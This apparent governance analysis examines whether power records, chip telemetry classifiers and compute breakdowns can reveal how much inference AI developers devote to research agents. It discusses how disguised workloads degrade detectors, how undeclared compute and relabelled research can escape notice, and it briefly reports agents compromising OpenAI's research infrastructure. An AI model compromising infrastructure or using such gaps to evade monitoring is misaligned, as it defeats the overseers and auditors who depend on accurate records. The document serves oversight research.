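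Moderate workforces of AI agents are too small to stand out in any of these records. At a site that draws 1.1 GW, hot weather or a pause in a training run could easily change the load by 1%, or 11 MW, which is about four times the most that 1,400 agents would need. If a developer at such a site doubled its agents from 1,400 to 2,800, the load would rise by no more than a quarter of 1%.

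## Telling research agents apart from other computing

Research agents are hard to detect from a site's electricity use because there are few of them and much of the other work on the same chips looks similar. Developers also run models to train, test and monitor new models and to answer customers. An outsider with a good estimate of a developer's total inference still has to work out how much of it came from research agents.

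### Other work that generates tokens

Reinforcement learning is probably the easiest workload to confuse with research agents. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. If the task is to fix a bug, a rollout involves the same loop of commands and results as a research agent's work. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers generate rollouts with the same software they use to serve customers.

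Rollouts take up much of the time in most measured training runs. In tests by Gholipour and colleagues, rollouts took 49% of each training step when answers were short and 58% when they were long. Earlier studies found shares between 70% and over 90%. The share tends to be near the top of this range for agents' many-step tasks. *PEARL* (2026) reports 81.8% for a model learning to fix software, even with four times as many chips generating rollouts as updating the model, and *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports about 95%. However, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that updating a small model took longer than generating its rollouts, even with only four attempts per task.

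If a developer devotes 100,000 chips to reinforcement learning and rollouts take 70% of the chips' time, the equivalent of 70,000 chips are generating text. Doubling the research progress of 1,000 people would take agents running on 280 to 1,400 chips. An outsider who overestimated the rollouts by 2%, or 1,400 chips, could miss the entire agent workforce.

Knowing which chips normally serve customers isn't enough to identify research agents, because those chips can also do other work. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a system that runs rollouts on customer-serving chips when they have spare capacity. A replayed day of real customer traffic used an average of only 18.9% of the chips' computing units. Using the spare capacity for rollouts made training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as on a fixed set of chips, without slowing customers' requests beyond the agreed limits. If activity on such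 chips rises at night, the cause could be rollouts, research agents or customers in another time zone.

Developers can also have a strong model write worked solutions to problems and then train the next model on them. The inference that produces this synthetic data is getting cheaper. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one set of benchmarks falls by a median factor of 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. The paper concludes that the conditions for models to improve their successors in this way are in place, but that outside data can't show whether developers are doing it.

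Research agents' sessions look similar to those used to test a new model, which can involve thousands of agent sessions on realistic software problems. They also look similar to customers' sessions, because researchers use the products their companies sell. Nearly 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, according to The Next Web, up from about 40% in August 2025. A researcher and a customer who ask Codex to fix similar bugs put similar loads on the chips.

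Developers often move chips between these uses. According to *Krishna Rao* (2026), an Invest Like the Best podcast interview with Anthropic's finance chief, the company meets daily to divide its compute between model development, internal use and customers. A monthly bill would combine all three. Even a bill for research alone would be hard to convert into work done because, as Epoch AI points out, failed jobs, debugging and waits between experiments leave research chips idle more often than chips in a final training run.

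### What classifiers can distinguish

Several groups have built classifiers that identify a chip's work from physical signals, mainly so that inspectors could enforce limits on training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings from the built-in monitoring on Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. Its classifier told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip, but accuracy was between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases of disguised training.

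An operator could tamper with readings from its own chips, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy when tested on models that were not in its training data. Disguising the workload made detection less reliable here too.

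A meter for a whole site gives less detail, but it can still detect the rhythm of a large training run, in which thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so power rises and falls about once a second. Ordinary inference lacks this rhythm because requests start and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter taking at least two readings a second and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. They have not yet tried the method at a real data centre. They also warn that testing a model on many questions at once can produce a similar rhythm, so an inspector might mistake testing for training.

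None of these methods identifies the purpose of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp put all inference in one class, which would include research agents, customers' requests and probably rollouts, because developers often generate rollouts on separate chips from the ones that update the model. Rahman and Tajdari mention another system, WAVE, that distinguishes families of inference work with 87% to 93% accuracy, but its measurements make the work take 13 to 54 times as long. Those families are also types of computation, so they don't identify who requested the work or why.

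Watching a chip's memory might help inspectors tell rollouts from research agents. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could recognise training by changes to a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and says this could be feasible within three years. Chips that generate rollouts receive new weights after each update, whereas a research agent can use the same weights for weeks. This method would not separate research agents from customer use, testing or synthetic data generation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as they converge.

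Power records are also a poor guide to the amount of computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham used measurements of A100 chips to calculate how much undeclared work could go undetected in a power record. With the power record alone, the upper bound was 116% of the chips' maximum output at their declared numerical precision, so the record ruled out almost nothing. With the most restrictive extra checks, such as rerunning the declared work, the bound fell to 5.9%.

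### What happened when OpenAI restricted Astra

OpenAI's security restrictions in the summer of 2026 provide a natural experiment on how much can go unnoticed in a total. On 20 July, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, after early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it also restricted Astra to higher-security environments.

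OpenAI reports that the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by another 59.2% the following week. Allocation to other model classes rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop.

These percentages imply that the total number of chips fell by only about 2%. If Astra-class models had 100 chips before the rule, they lost 59.2, and other models gained 85% of that, or about 50. That gain was a 17.2% increase, so the other models must have started with about 293. Astra-class models' share of the chips therefore fell from about a quarter to about a ninth.

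An outsider who saw only the total would have noticed almost nothing, even though the company had cut work on its most advanced class of model by more than half in a week. A 2% change is within the normal variation of a large site's power use, and a classifier would have detected reinforcement learning both before and after the cut. Estimates of output based on the total would also have been wrong, because smaller models generate more tokens per chip.

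The purpose of the work was also changing. Between 20 July and 6 August, OpenAI used most of the chips running Astra-class experiments to test safety and security improvements. Even an outsider who knew that the chips were training Astra might have assumed that OpenAI was making it more capable.

The figures cover reinforcement learning, not research agents, and they come from one company in one week. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with researchers switching to other models, which fits what some of them reported. But a similar shift could easily hide the compute used by research agents. In the example of 100,000 chips for reinforcement learning, a 2% drop would free 2,000 chips, more than enough to run the agents that could double the research progress of 1,000 people.

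### Inflating agent use

A company that wants to look highly automated can let its agents waste tokens. Staff at several large companies have wasted tokens on their own initiative. Fortune (2026) reported in April that a Meta employee had built a leaderboard of AI use covering more than 85,000 colleagues, with titles such as "Token Legend" for the heaviest users. In May, Fortune cited a *Financial Times* report that Amazon employees were running an internal AI tool on trivial tasks to climb a similar ranking. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, describes developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce deliberately wasting tokens because they treated usage figures as targets.

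These cases show that people will inflate token counts when a ranking rewards it, though none involved a claim about the pace of AI research. Inflating the counts takes little effort. An agent working at ordinary speed costs an estimated $24 an hour at list price, so four agents left running around the clock would cost about $2,300 a day. That is close to the $2,400 a day that OpenAI's median researcher used in October, according to the company's November report.

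A low number of tokens per agent-hour could reveal idle agents. Wasteful agents are harder to detect because they use tokens at a normal rate. An agent that keeps rewriting the same file may use about as many tokens as one that finds an important bug.

A developer can also choose the price that best suits its claim. *Tokenmaxxing Leaderboards Drive AI Waste*, an unofficial summary of the Meta episode, says that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days, worth $900 million at Anthropic's list prices but perhaps little more than $100 million after discounts. The higher figure is about $15 per million tokens. Peter Steinberger's tokens at OpenAI cost an average of $2.16 per million, and at that rate Meta's would have cost $130 million. The $900 million figure may therefore not fully account for the lower price of cached input.

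Changing who counts as a researcher has a similar effect. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, and the 1,000 in its research organisation use $3.26 million of inference a day at list prices. Of that, 400 scientists use $2.8 million. The company could report $7,000 a day per scientist to show how automated its research has become. To look more restrained, it could convert the $3.26 million to its own cost, at 25 cents on the dollar, divide by all 5,000 employees and report $163 a day per employee. Both figures would be accurate, although the first is 43 times the second.

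### Hiding agent use

Developers that want their research to appear slower can record research inference as something else. For example, they might record an agent's work on making a model cheaper to run as product improvement, or its search for weaknesses in a new training method as testing. These labels can be honest, but because a lot of work has more than one purpose, a developer can often choose the label that suits it.

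Some rollouts could also produce research. A developer could use real problems from its laboratory as training tasks and keep any good solutions. The same tokens would then both train a model and advance the developer's research, and the developer could reasonably report all of them as training.

Small shifts of this kind would be hard to notice. At 60 cents on the dollar, agents for 1,000 OpenAI researchers would account for about 1% to 3.4% of the company's compute spending. Recording half of that as testing or training would move less than 2% of the total between categories.

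### Why a shortage of compute is better evidence than a surplus

A compute check can refute a large claim even if an outsider can't tell research agents apart from other work, because research inference can't exceed total inference. Any rollouts or customer requests in that total leave less for research. Suppose a developer's claim requires 50,000 agents, but all the developer's chips together could run only 10,000. The claim fails unless each agent does at least five times as much work as the calculation assumed.

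Having enough compute for a claimed speedup doesn't confirm the claim. A developer with enough chips for 500,000 agents might be running 50,000, or 500, and using the rest of the chips for customers and training rollouts. Rapid growth in total compute is also weak evidence, because developers buy more chips to serve customers and train larger models whether or not agents speed up their research. Direct records of agent use are better evidence, but wasteful agents can inflate the recorded use.

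The check is weakest against a developer that is hiding a speedup. A company that denies using agents to accelerate its research makes no claim that requires compute, so an outsider can't disprove its account by showing that it has too few chips. The outsider would have to show that some of the company's inference was used for research, which isn't yet possible with meters and classifiers.

The amount of computing that could escape notice is large compared with what agents need. If the 5.9% limit from Kimpson and colleagues' strictest checks applied to a 1-gigawatt site, the chips doing that much undeclared work would draw roughly 59 MW. The agents for a fourfold research speedup at a developer with 1,000 researchers would need 3 to 17 MW if each agent-hour replaced one human hour. The comparison is rough, because the limit counts arithmetic operations on an older chip and agents often spend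 more time moving data than calculating. But a developer wouldn't normally need to hide the computing, because it could truthfully declare the work as inference and leave out the purpose.

Telling research agents apart from other computing matters most under an agreed slowdown of AI research, when developers have the strongest incentive to hide a speedup. A developer's total compute would reveal secret research only if the agreement also limited how many chips the developer could use for everything else.

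### Would a detailed breakdown solve the problem?

Developers could publish breakdowns of their compute by purpose, model and price basis. OpenAI's September report did part of this by separating Astra-class models from others, which revealed a shift that was not visible in the total. OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by type of research work, using categories developed by Epoch AI. At least one company therefore has records detailed enough for a partial breakdown.

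To be useful for a compute check, the breakdown would need the following figures for the month of the claim.

| Figure | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours for research agents, rollouts, synthetic data, testing, monitoring, experiments, other training, customers and idle time, adding up to the total | Work removed from one category has to appear in another |
| Chip-hours and tokens for each model within those categories | A switch between models can leave the total almost unchanged |
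| Fresh input, cached input and output tokens, with both list price and actual cost | The same tokens can have very different values |
| Agent-hours, with waiting time and subagents shown separately | Idle or duplicated agents inflate running time |
| The number of people covered, who counts as a researcher, and total use as well as the median | An average depends on whom it includes |
| A rule for work with two purposes | A rollout can also solve a research problem |
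| Whether the total includes models run by cloud companies | The developer may not be able to use those chips for research |

The last row matters because Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own clouds. Epoch AI notes that the model's developer earns money from this computing but may not control it.

Inspectors could check part of such a breakdown with hardware measurements. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one chip drew during its declared work (reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle). A monitor that flagged anything different caught at least 99.9% of the five-second periods containing undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used a very small model, and the method depends on an honest and complete recording of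 the declared work. The method could help show that chips listed under inference were not training a model, but not whether a customer or a researcher had asked for the text.

An auditor could test that distinction by sampling the developer's session records to see who started the work and what happened to the output. Work for paying customers also leaves evidence outside the company, such as invoices. If a developer recorded research as customer use, it would have tokens that nobody had paid for, though it might attribute them to free users. Testing, rollouts and synthetic data leave no such outside evidence, so a developer that wanted to hide research would probably record it under those categories. An auditor should therefore sample them most heavily. Companies may refuse to publish this much detail about how they divide their compute, but they could show it to an auditor in confidence.

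Even a complete and honest breakdown would count wasted tokens as research inference. To judge a speedup claim, an auditor would also need to know how many of the agents' tasks succeeded, how long those tasks would have taken a person, and how often people had to step in. OpenAI already publishes some of these figures.
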